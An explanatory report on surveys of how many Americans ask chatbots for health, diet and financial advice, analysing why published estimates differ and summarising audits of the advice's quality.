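# Who uses chatbots for health and financial advice, and does it improve their decisions?

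## What do surveys of chatbot advice measure, and why do their figures differ?

A chatbot (conversational AI) is a program that answers free-text questions in conversation. Current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose chatbots, which respond to almost any prompt (what the user writes). Many people now ask them about their health and money. They paste in blood test results, ask whether a rash can wait until Monday, request a week of low-salt meals, or ask whether to pay off a credit card before saving for retirement.

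Researchers who study these medical, dietary and financial questions want to know how many people ask them and whether the answers leave people better off. Most of the evidence is American and dates from 2025 and 2026. Published estimates of how many adults ask chatbots such questions range from under 10% to over 60%. The estimates differ mainly because pollsters ask about different periods, groups and kinds of software, and very little of the difference is due to chance. Journalists then often report a figure about one thing as a figure about another.

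### From asking to outcome

Suppose a woman notices that one of her calves has swollen and asks a chatbot about it. Her use of the chatbot is separate from advice quality, which is how well the answer matches expert judgement or an accepted standard, whatever she then does. Swelling in one leg can mean a blood clot, so a good answer is to see a doctor promptly. She may act on the answer or ignore it. Decision quality is how well her eventual choice matches expert judgement, an accepted standard or her own interests. The outcome is the state of her leg some weeks later.

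These five things often don't go together. She can ignore sound advice, stay at home and still recover. A man who puts all his savings into one company's shares and sees them double has made a poor decision with a good outcome, and anyone who looked only at his gains would count the advice behind it as a success.

Surveys can establish that people asked a chatbot for advice, to the extent that respondents remember and answer honestly. They can also record what people say they did next, but respondents who report that a chatbot "helped" are judging their own decisions, usually without knowing how they would have fared otherwise. Conversation logs, which AI companies keep and sometimes analyse, show what people typed and how the chatbot replied. Logs do not depend on memory, but they normally end before the person acts.

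Researchers measure advice quality with audits, in which they give a chatbot a fixed set of prompts and grade its responses. In medicine, the prompts are often vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients. Graders look mainly at the disposition, which is the level of care a person chooses or is told to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Undertriage means directing someone to less urgent care than their condition needs. However, audits don't involve real patients, and vignettes list the symptoms that matter, which a worried person may leave out when typing to a chatbot.

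Measuring decision quality requires a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people at random to decide with or without a chatbot and then compare their choices. Outcomes are even harder to measure. A trial can follow patients for months, but a decision about retirement savings takes decades to show its full effects, so economists simulate them. They put the chatbot's advice into a life cycle model, an economic model of how a household should save, spend and invest from early adulthood to death. The model estimates what happens to a household that follows the advice, for example by holding a smaller share of its savings in stocks. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions about wages and investment returns, and the simulation assumes that the household does what the chatbot recommends.

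### Recall windows and what counts as AI

Nearly all the adoption figures come from surveys, and a single survey question can yield several of them. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 US adults in May 2026 how often they used AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice. Seven percent answered every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month and 31% "occasionally", while 41% answered never. The share of adults who use AI for this purpose could therefore be reported as 7%, 20%, 29% or about 60%, depending on whether it counts daily use, at least weekly use, at least monthly use or any use.

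The recall window, the period a question covers, can make a large difference to the figure. About ten weeks earlier, KFF (2026) had asked a separate random sample whether they had turned to AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year, and 32% had. Chatbot use was growing, but almost certainly not fast enough to go from 32% to nearly 60% in ten weeks. A likelier explanation is that the later survey offered the answer "occasionally", which has no period attached, so people could choose it if they had tried a chatbot only once or couldn't remember when.

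In the same week as the earlier KFF poll, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 adults online for a publisher of medical reference works and got 62%, according to Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026). The published description mentions no recall window, and its examples of AI tools include the voice assistants Siri and Google Assistant, which many people had on their phones long before ChatGPT existed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is at the low end, with 20% in March 2026. Its interviewers read out a list of eight activities over the telephone, one of which was "medical advice". Someone who has asked ChatGPT to explain a cholesterol reading might well say no to that and yes to KFF's "information or advice".

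Search engines also make AI use harder to count, because several now place an AI-written answer above the list of links. In April 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 79% of US adults were likely to look online for an answer about a symptom or condition, and that nearly two-thirds of those had seen AI-generated responses. That is about half of all adults, many of whom never set out to consult an AI. Whether they report this in a survey depends on whether they think the question covers AI answers in search results.

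Two estimates from late 2025 gave similar figures for different periods. Burke-Garcia (2025), of the research organisation NORC, reported that about a quarter of adults had turned to AI for health information, with no time limit in the description. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026), the West Health–Gallup poll found that roughly a quarter had done so in the past 30 days. Taken literally, these figures would mean that almost everyone who had ever asked AI about health had done so in the past month. Gallup's definition of AI was probably wider. In West Health–Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% of these recent users had used a general chatbot, 55% had used AI inside a web search, and 17% had used a wearable device such as a fitness watch. Sixty-one percent of a quarter is about 15%, which is a better estimate of the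 share of adults who had asked a chatbot like ChatGPT a health question that month.

### The missing base

Every survey percentage is a share of some group, called its base. Intuit Credit Karma, an American personal finance company, surveyed 1,019 adults online in August 2025. *The rise of fin-AI*, the company's own account of the survey, reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that 66% of Americans "who have used gen AI before" had used it to seek financial advice. Generative AI is software that produces text or images, and it includes chatbots. Without the words about prior use, the figure would become a claim about two-thirds of all Americans.

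The same account reports that only 51% of Americans look for financial advice or information online at all, which counts against that reading. Multiplying Credit Karma's figure by the share of adults who use AI converts it into a share of all adults. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) provides a good estimate of AI use from a month or two later. In a random sample of 4,073 adults, 55% had given an AI tool a prompt in the past three months. Two-thirds of 55% is about 36%, which may be low because Credit Karma's base has no three-month limit. Quinnipiac found in April 2025 that 33% of adults had never used AI tools, and using the other 67% as the base gives about 44%. Both estimates are under half of adults, and both assume that the AI users in Credit Karma's online sample resemble AI users in general.

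*Fortune* (2025) reported that two-thirds of adults who had used AI for financial advice had "actually followed it", but Credit Karma's two-thirds figure was for people who had asked for advice. Credit Karma reported that 85% of those who asked had acted on the advice. *Fortune* also said that over half of those who had used AI for advice had made a poor financial decision. Credit Karma asked about poor decisions only among people who had acted on the advice, and 52% of them reported one, which works out at 44% of everyone who asked.

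The original has the same problem. It reports that 65% of "gen AI users" seek financial guidance from AI "often" and that 66% have ever sought it. If both percentages had the same base, nearly everyone who had ever asked would be asking often. The 65% presumably covers only people who had already asked for financial advice, but this is not clear from the text. The *Miami Herald* version, published in June 2026, also called the findings "new data" ten months after the fieldwork.

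### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters usually print a margin of error beside their figures. For a simple random sample it follows from

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share who gave the answer, *n* is the number of people asked, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that takes in 95% of random samples. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With 500 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or 4.4 percentage points. With 5,000 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25/5,000), or 1.4 points. Ten times the sample, and ten times the interviews to pay for, makes the margin only about three times smaller.

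Real margins of error are wider than this because pollsters weight their data. If a sample has too few young men, each one who answered counts for more, so the estimate depends more on fewer people. Statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points, while the published margin, which includes the design effect, is 3.3. Even the wider margin is far too small to explain the gap between Quinnipiac's 20% and Merck's 62%.

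One experiment found no clear effect from what pollsters call the technology. In June 2025 the polling company Verasight split a sample at random. It asked one half about "an artificial intelligence tool", and 52.5% of these 490 people said they had used one for health-related information in the past year (*Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*). It asked the other half about "a large language model", and 49.1% of these 510 people said they had (*Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*). The published margins of error for the two halves are 5.4 and 5.3 points. For independent samples, the margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 7.6 points, so the 3.4-point gap is well within what chance alone could produce. The share who used AI for health at least weekly was slightly higher with the "model"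 wording, at 17% against 15%.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that wording doesn't affect answers, because the data are compatible with a true difference of up to 11 points. Given its design effect, Verasight would have needed about 2,500 people in each half to distinguish a gap of 3.4 points from chance. Both versions also named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so respondents who had never heard of a large language model could still recognise what the question was about. Without those examples, the gap might have been larger.

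The formula also requires a random sample. To build a probability-based panel, a pollster selects people at random from the whole population, often by postal address, and invites them to join. People sign up for opt-in panels themselves, usually online, and tend to use technology more than the general population. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few pensioners, but it cannot easily correct for the fact that a 70-year-old who fills in online surveys is more comfortable with software than most people of that age. To address this, KFF weights by how often people use the internet and interviews some respondents by telephone. Firms that poll online from non-random panels often publish a "credibility interval" or "credible interval" instead of a margin of error. The interval is presented in the same way but is based on a statistical model, and it does not account for any excess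 of heavy technology users that the weighting misses.

It is hard to tell from these polls how much opt-in recruitment raises the figures for AI use. Merck's figure came from an online panel and KFF's from a random sample, but the two questions also asked about different time periods and counted different things as AI. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### Who paid, and the TD Bank jump

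Several of the highest figures come from surveys that companies commissioned. Merck Manuals mentions its own AI search tool in the article announcing its 62% figure, and Credit Karma's business is helping people with their money. Sponsorship doesn't make these numbers false, but a sponsor decides what to ask and which results to publicise. Companies also often release percentages without the questions behind them, whereas KFF and Quinnipiac publish the exact wording.

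The *AI Insights Report* (2025) from TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, stated that "only one-in-ten Americans" used AI to manage personal finances. A year later, the bank's *Artificial Intelligence at the Consumer Inflection Point* (2026) put the share at 55% and called the rise a significant increase.

The sample changed between TD's two American surveys. In March 2025 the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,500 adults from its own panel. In February 2026 a different firm, Big Village, questioned 2,504 members of an online panel. Ipsos' *Canadians Are Embracing AI For Everyday Financial Tasks* (2026) shows that TD still used Ipsos for its Canadian survey that month, so a like-for-like American comparison was possible. The question may have changed too, but TD didn't print its wording in either report. In its press release, TD Bank (2026) described the 10% as people using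 AI "to help manage their personal finances" and the 55% as people using it "to aid their financial management decisions", which sounds slightly broader.

There are good reasons to distrust the 10% figure. TD Bank (2025) announced in a press release that 61% of Millennials were already using AI to manage their finances. If Millennials made up about 28% of the 2025 sample, as they did in 2026, those users alone would have been 17% of all adults. However, in a summary of the survey, TD Bank described the 61% as covering tasks "from budgeting to credit monitoring", which is much broader than asking a chatbot questions. The full report introduces the number in a sentence about how comfortable Millennials are with such tools, so it may not measure use at all. The 10% is even harder to reconcile with the 32% of 2025 respondents who agreed that AI had helped them improve their financial situation.

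A change of wording therefore looks like the bigger culprit, with the change of panel perhaps adding to it. Had Big Village's panel been far keener on AI than Ipsos's, comfort with AI money tools should have jumped too, and it barely moved: from 60% to 62% for budgeting and from 59% to 61% for automating savings goals. (General trust in AI did rise, from 50% to 62%, so the panels may still differ somewhat.)

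Press coverage then made the comparison seem firmer than it was. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* described "managing finances" as asking large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude for financial advice, though neither TD report describes it that way. Reuters Plus, the news agency's studio for sponsored content, wrote that only 10% of "the 2,500 respondents" had been using AI this way 12 months before, as though TD had surveyed the same people both times.

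Some of the growth was real. Quinnipiac polled by the same method in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of adults who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Research into topics people were curious about grew the most of the activities it asked about both times, rising 14 points to 51%, while TD's figure for financial use rose 45 points over nearly the same months. J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025) found that 51% of consumers were already using an AI tool for financial advice or information by September 2025, half a year after TD's first survey.

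## How many people ask chatbots about their health, and what do they ask?

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. The best estimate comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan polling organisation that surveyed 3,488 members of its probability-based panel from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew first asked whether they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, and 51% said they did. It then showed those users a list of eight "health and medical reasons" for using one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of all adults, or about 90 million people, use a chatbot for at least one of these reasons. They make up two-thirds of all chatbot users.

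Because Pew asked only about chatbots, respondents had little reason to count AI summaries in search results or readings from a smartwatch. The list also reminded them of uses they might not think of as medical advice, which seems to matter a good deal. In a February 2026 Pew survey described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), at most a quarter of adults used chatbots for "medical advice". Overall chatbot use was already 49% by then, so growth between February and June can explain only a little of the gap.

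Other organisations found similar figures using their own questions. KFF's figure for the past year, from February and March 2026, was 32%, which is within sampling error of Pew's. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which announced the West Health–Gallup poll, reports that one adult in four, or 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice as of late 2025. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) gives NORC's figure as 27%. *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports 32% from an online survey by Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies and advises them. Rock Health matched its sample to the census by age, gender, region, race and income, but the sample was not random, unlike those of the other polls in the table.

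| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults | What it counted | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC (Burke-Garcia) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Used AI at least once to get health information | 27% | ±4.1 |
| West Health–Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% | ±2.1 |
| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | 8,000 | Ever used an AI chatbot for at least one of four kinds of health information | 32% | none given |
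| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% | ±3 |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least monthly | 29% | ±3 |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% | ±1.8 |

The largest gap in the table is the nine points between Gallup and Pew. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. But the midpoints of the two surveys were about seven months apart, and in KFF's polls the share of adults who never ask AI about health has been falling by roughly a point a month. Growth in use could therefore explain most of the gap, and question wording could explain the rest.

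### The people who hardly ever ask

Estimates well above a third tend to come from surveys with an answer option for people who seldom ask chatbots about health. KFF's total of nearly 60% included the 31% who chose "occasionally", and Verasight's 52% included 21% who had used AI for health only once or twice in the past year. In October 2025, Pew asked 5,111 adults how often they got health information from chatbots, and 59% answered never, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. That leaves about 41% who did so at least rarely, compared with the 34% Pew found eight months later with its list of reasons. Because the two questions differed, the lower figure doesn't show that use fell.

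Excluding the least frequent users lowers KFF's figure to 29%, Verasight's to 31% and Pew's to 22%. The surveys therefore differ mostly in how many people they find who have tried a chatbot a few times. Estimates of regular use are closer. Rock Health found that 64% of its AI health users asked at least weekly, or about 20% of all adults, and KFF's May figure was also 20%.

KFF's total is also hard to accept as a count of chatbot users because it would mean that more adults use chatbots for health (59%) than use them at all (51% in Pew's survey a month later). KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", so some people were probably thinking of the AI summaries above search results, which six in ten adults read, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Others may have tried a chatbot once but would not say they "ever use" one.

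It is unclear what period Gallup's figure of one in four adults covers. The Associated Press reported it as use within the past 30 days. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's own account by Raynes and Maese, gives no period for the figure and uses the 30-day window only for a group of recent users, whose size it omits. If the 25% covers any past use, fewer adults had asked in the past month, and the earlier estimate of 15% for general chatbots is too high. But another Gallup figure implies a larger number of recent users. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of information or advice from AI, and they project this to 14 million adults. That would require 100 million recent users, but West Health puts the number who had used AI for health at 66 million. At least one of these figures must be wrong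 or have a different base from the one stated.

### Growth since 2024

In KFF surveys, the share of adults who used AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. The share who never used it for health fell from 63% to 41%.

| How often adults use AI for health information and advice (KFF) | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
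| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

Daily use barely changed. Over half of the people who left the "never" group seem to have become occasional users, although KFF interviewed different people each time and so could not track individuals. The question's wording may also have changed slightly. KFF's report on the 2024 poll refers to "AI chatbots", while the 2026 questionnaire uses "AI tools or chatbots". The broader phrase could explain a few points of the fall in "never" answers, but it is unlikely to explain all 22.

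Rock Health's figure doubled from 16% to 32% in one year, which is faster than KFF's trend. Some of the difference arises because Rock Health counts everyone who has ever asked a chatbot about their health, including people who did so once and never went back, so the total keeps growing as long as new people try it. The people in its online sample may also have started using chatbots sooner than the population as a whole.

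NORC also repeated its survey. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use rose again, with the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. This fits KFF's finding that most of the growth has come from new users rather than from people asking more often.

Much of the rise reflects the spread of chatbots. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew they had used one, and 28% had heard nothing about them. Pew has since changed the question from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. The increase to 51% therefore probably understates the real growth.

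### Symptoms, test results and treatments

Symptoms are the most common medical subject. A quarter of adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. Pew's list also included treatments (22%), learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), understanding lab results (20%) and deciding whether to go to a doctor (15%). The other three items are reasons for asking: to get health information quickly (28%), to get it at little or no cost (22%) and to get information people are uncomfortable talking about (18%).

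These are shares of all adults. Among chatbot users, the shares are about twice as high, at 50% for symptoms and 29% for deciding whether to see a doctor.

KFF asked about similar subjects four months before Pew, and its results are within three percentage points of Pew's wherever the two lists overlap. Gallup's and Rock Health's percentages are much larger because they are shares of only those people who use AI for health. A dash in the table means the organisation published no comparable figure.

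| Subject | Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew), all adults | KFF, all adults | Raynes and Maese (Gallup), AI health users in past 30 days | Rock Health, anyone who has used a chatbot for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 25% | 27% | 58% | 56% |
| Treatments | 22% | 19% | – | 59% |
| Lab results | 20% | 19% | – | – |
| Whether to see a doctor | 15% | 16% | – | – |
| Medicines or their side effects | – | – | 46% | 55% |
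| Nutrition or exercise | – | – | 59% | – |

The survey questions do not match exactly. KFF's 27% includes people who looked up general information about a condition, and its 19% for lab results also covers other tests and diagnoses. Gallup asked more broadly about interpreting medical information, which 44% of recent users had done, and about researching a diagnosis or condition, which 38% had done.

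Many of these questions come from people who are already in contact with a doctor, since someone who asks about a lab result has had a test and someone who asks about a diagnosis has usually received one. The chatbot is mostly explaining what a professional has found, and people often give it the document itself. 13% of adults told KFF that they had entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool. A chatbot can still do harm by explaining a result wrongly, but a doctor has at least seen the patient.

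Questions about symptoms and about whether to see a doctor carry more risk, because the answer may determine whether the person sees a professional at all. Pew's figure of 15% of adults probably understates how many people let a chatbot influence that decision, since someone who asks only what is causing a headache may stay home if the reply is reassuring.

Questions about medicines can fall into either group. In the Associated Press report that PBS carried, Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about symptoms from them instead of calling her doctor. Pew's list had no item for side effects, but people like her could have ticked "symptoms" or "treatments".

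Mental health adds few people to the total, because most of those who ask about it also ask about physical health. In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health in the past year, 16% for mental health, and 32% for at least one of the two, so only about 3% had used it for mental health alone. Those who used it for mental health wanted advice or coping skills (11% of all adults), information about symptoms or a condition (11%) and comparisons of treatments (10%). Nine percent had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% had asked for help deciding whether to seek professional care.

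YouGov, which polls an opt-in online panel, found lower figures when it surveyed 2,494 American adults from 15 to 17 July 2026. Understanding symptoms and researching a condition were the most common uses, at 18% each, followed by medical terms and side effects, at 12% each. YouGov describes these as percentages of people who had used AI for health in the past three months, but they are much more plausible as percentages of all adults, because over half of the recent users in Gallup's poll had asked about symptoms. The three-month window would then help explain why the figures are lower than Pew's.

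### Chatbots beside doctors and search engines

Chatbots are still a minor source of health information for Americans. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports an October 2025 survey in which chatbots ranked last of seven sources. It found that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% from doctors and other health care providers, 66% from people with a similar health problem, 60% from major health websites, 46% from news organisations, 45% from government health agencies and 36% from social media. Only 7% turned to chatbots often or extremely often, compared with 51% for providers.

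KFF, unlike Pew, included search engines in its list of sources. It found that 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine and 32% from AI.

YouGov asked which source people had turned to first in the previous three months. Search engines led with 24%, followed by health professionals (22%), health websites (12%), friends or family (12%), AI tools (8%), social media (5%) and online forums (2%). If about a third of adults use chatbots for health and only 8% go to them first, most users must usually start elsewhere. The comparison is rough, since some of that third may have had no health question in those three months.

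So far, people seem to be adding chatbots to their other sources. Rock Health found that use of established digital sources, such as online search and health websites, rose by three points in the same year chatbot use doubled. In Pew's October survey, 73% of adults got health information at least sometimes from three or more of the seven sources.

### What OpenAI counts

AI companies can count health questions directly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) said that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. OpenAI's report on health care, published the same month, put the number at 40 million people a day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) added that health care made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people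 use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* gave the report's weekly figure as 200 million. The weekly figures may differ because the first includes "wellness", which could cover topics such as insomnia and jogging plans.

The daily figure of 40 million covers different people on different days. Over a week, 40 million a day adds up to 280 million, counting each person once for every day they ask. If those were 230 million different people, they asked on an average of 1.2 days each that week. Nearly all of them must therefore have asked on only one or two days, which agrees with the American surveys, in which most people ask only now and then.

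These counts are larger than any survey could be. But OpenAI did not break down the global figure of 230 million by country, so nobcan work out what share of American or British adults it includes. The company sees accounts, and one person may have two or a couple may share one. It also has to decide which conversations concern health. A nursing student revising for an exam and a man with chest pain may type nearly the same words, and OpenAI cannot always tell from the log which of them has a decision to make.

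Message counts can also give a very different impression from surveys. Axios reported that ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million questions about health insurance a week. Even if each of the 230 million weekly users asked only one health question, insurance would account for less than 1% of health questions. But in Rock Health's survey, almost a third of the Americans who had used a chatbot for health had asked about matters such as insurance or finding a provider. Both figures can be right, because most people have insurance problems only occasionally and many ChatGPT users live in countries where private health insurance matters much less.

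## How are chatbots used for diet and nutrition, and is the advice sound?

About as many Americans use chatbots for diet information as for medical advice. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of the 2,605 chatbot users said they used one "to get diet and fitness information" and 42% to get medical advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Each group makes up 20% of all adults. The diet figure includes people who wanted only an exercise routine. The 34% estimate came from Pew's later list of eight health reasons, which had no item for diet, so it may leave out some people who ask chatbots only about food.

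Many diet and nutrition requests are practical. The New York Times received over 500 replies when it asked readers how they used chatbots for nutrition, according to *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, The Star's reprint of the article. A 76-year-old vegan whose doctor had told her to eat chicken and steak got high-protein menus based on lentils and quinoa from ChatGPT. A teacher with high blood pressure used it to track his sodium and potassium, and to remind him on Fridays that there might be doughnuts in the break room. Most replies were enthusiastic, but readers who are pleased with a chatbot may be more likely to write in.

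The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, which represents American dietitians, found a higher figure than Pew. One in three of the 1,000 adults in its survey, published in January 2026, had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to create a nutrition or weight-loss plan, according to Nutrition Insight's *US consumers turn to unaccredited nutrition advice from social media influencers*. Making a plan is only one way of getting diet information, so the share should be lower than Pew's 20%. A third of adults would also be two-thirds of all the chatbot users Pew found.

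Sampling error of about three points cannot explain the gap. The Academy may have surveyed people who use technology more than most, or its respondents may have counted AI features in weight-loss apps. The Academy also released the survey to launch a campaign promoting dietitians. In the survey, 43% said they did not trust AI for nutrition advice, and 44% had no interest in working with a dietitian.

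### Gallup's two figures for nutrition

Nutrition or exercise was the most common subject in the West Health–Gallup survey, but the published percentages for it differ. Raynes and Maese report 59%, while West Health–Gallup's online data page gives 24%. The figures for the other subjects differ by almost the same ratio.

| Subject, past 30 days | Raynes and Maese | West Health-Gallup data page | Second figure divided by first |
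|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 59% | 24% | 0.41 |
| Physical symptoms | 58% | 23% | 0.40 |
| Medication side effects | 46% | 18% | 0.39 |
| Interpreting medical information | 44% | 18% | 0.41 |
| A diagnosis or condition | 38% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Mental health | 24% | 10% | 0.42 |

The ratio is so steady that both columns almost certainly come from the same answers, divided by the sizes of different groups. If the same people make up 59% of one group and 24% of another, the first group must be about 41% as large as the second. West Health says the first group is adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. The data page has no label for the second.

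Gallup's figures imply that probably 15% to 17% of all adults asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past month. The lower estimate is 59% of the 25% of adults who had recently used AI for health. The higher estimate is 24% of adults who use AI for any purpose, who make up about 70% of the population. Gallup's second base is more likely to be this group than all adults. If it were all adults, about 40% of them would have used AI for health in a single month, which conflicts with Gallup's headline figure of 25%. With the smaller base, the share is 28%, which is close to the headline.

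This could also explain why Gallup's estimate that 14 million people skipped a visit did not fit its other figures. The estimate fits only if recent health users are about 40% of all adults, so whoever calculated it may have mistaken AI users for the whole population. If recent health users are 28% of adults, the estimate would be about 10 million. If the mistake is instead in the 25% headline, then 24% of all adults had asked about nutrition or exercise in one month. That would be higher than the 20% who told Pew they had ever used a chatbot for diet and fitness, although Gallup also counted AI answers in web searches.

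### Who asks about food

For every purpose listed in Pew's survey, including diet and fitness, adults under 50 were more likely than older people to use chatbots. White adults were the least likely racial or ethnic group to use them for diet and fitness.

In *The Impact of Demographic Factors on Adults’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Aldahash, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults aged 18 to 64 in Saudi Arabia between December 2025 and March 2026. Women, younger adults, single people and those without a chronic disease were more likely to use AI for nutrition. After the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics, only age still predicted frequent use, which was less common among those aged 41 and over.

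Of the 439 people in the analysis, 380 (87%) used AI for nutrition. This does not show how common such use is among Saudis, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, a university, a nutrition clinic and similar places. The sample size is also uncertain, since the abstract gives it as 446. Comparisons between groups are somewhat more useful than the overall percentage, although only 59 participants did not use AI for nutrition.

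The same study found that people's attitudes to AI predicted how much they relied on it for nutrition better than their demographic characteristics did. This is less informative than it sounds, because the attitude score partly measured willingness to depend on AI and the practice score measured how often people depended on it, so the two were bound to correlate.

A German sample was closer to the general population. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, used a commercial panel matched to the country's adults on age, gender and education. Of the 774 people whose answers they analysed, 31.3% said they had used AI for health or nutrition information, so some of these users may never have asked about food. Only 7% of participants were retired, so the sample probably included few older people.

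König and colleagues also tested whether people judge nutrition advice differently when they know that AI wrote it. Participants read a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks, and half of the texts carried a note saying that ChatGPT wrote them. The note did not change how trustworthy people found the text or whether they intended to act on it. But only 41.5% of those shown the note could later say that AI was the source, so the experiment mostly shows that people overlook such labels. Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice the label. A nutrition scientist checked the three texts beforehand and made no corrections, so ChatGPT answered at least these common questions acceptably in September 2024.

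### The BMJ Open audit

Chatbots did much worse in an audit that used harder questions. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects, for a total of 250 answers, 50 of them about nutrition. Some questions were closed, usually with one correct answer, and others were open-ended and typically called for a list.

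Two experts in each subject rated the answers against preset criteria. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Overall, 30% of answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

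The chatbots gave their worst answers on nutrition. Tiller told the New York Times that 72% of the nutrition answers (36 of 50) were ineffective or harmful if followed. If those 36 were the nutrition answers rated problematic, then so were 88 of the 200 answers on other subjects, or 44%. On a standardised score where higher numbers mean worse answers than expected, nutrition scored +4.35, athletic performance +3.74, stem cells +1.25, cancer −2.12 and vaccines −2.57.

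The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. One was "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). The question assumes that raw milk is good for people, so a good answer would challenge that assumption and explain that unpasteurised milk can carry dangerous bacteria, rather than simply suggest an amount. The chatbots in the audit refused only two of the 250 questions, and neither was about food.

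Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the audit, defends its leading questions in *When AI gets health questions wrong*, arguing that people's real questions are shaped by confusion, headlines and prior beliefs, so tests should include more than neat, neutral ones. This is a good reason to include leading questions, but the audit had no matching neutral questions to compare them with, so it can't show how much of the 72% is due to the wording. The researchers accept that their method may have overstated how often chatbots give problematic answers.

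Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. This is a particular concern for nutrition, because requests for a week of meals or a way to lose weight are open-ended.

Users are often advised to ask the chatbot for references and check that they come from reliable sources, but this helps only if they look the references up. In the audit, some citations were invented, the typical reference list was only 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

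All these results come from early 2025 models, many of which the companies have since updated. Tiller thinks chatbots probably give better answers now but doubts that all the problems are gone.

*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, an audit of advice for recreational female marathon runners, tested newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers asked each question ten times. The chatbots gave broadly similar advice on carbohydrates. ChatGPT recommended 6 to 11 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, Gemini 7 to 12, and Claude 8 to 12 for the three days of loading before a race. For a 60-kilogram runner, the lower limits range from 360 to 480 grams a day, a difference of about two large bowls of cooked pasta. These answers look far more conventional than many in the BMJ Open audit, though their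 similarity does not prove that the advice is right.

Dietitians, doctors and websites make mistakes too, so audits should also compare chatbots with them. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots' and human experts' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.34% of the experts' answers as incorrect, against 5.36% of the chatbots'. They found no incorrect answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, which are older than the models in the BMJ Open audit. The questions covered only weight-loss surgery, so the result can't be extended to dietary advice in general. But it suggests that the 72% reflects the choice of questions as well as the chatbots' ability.

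### Meal plans with too few calories

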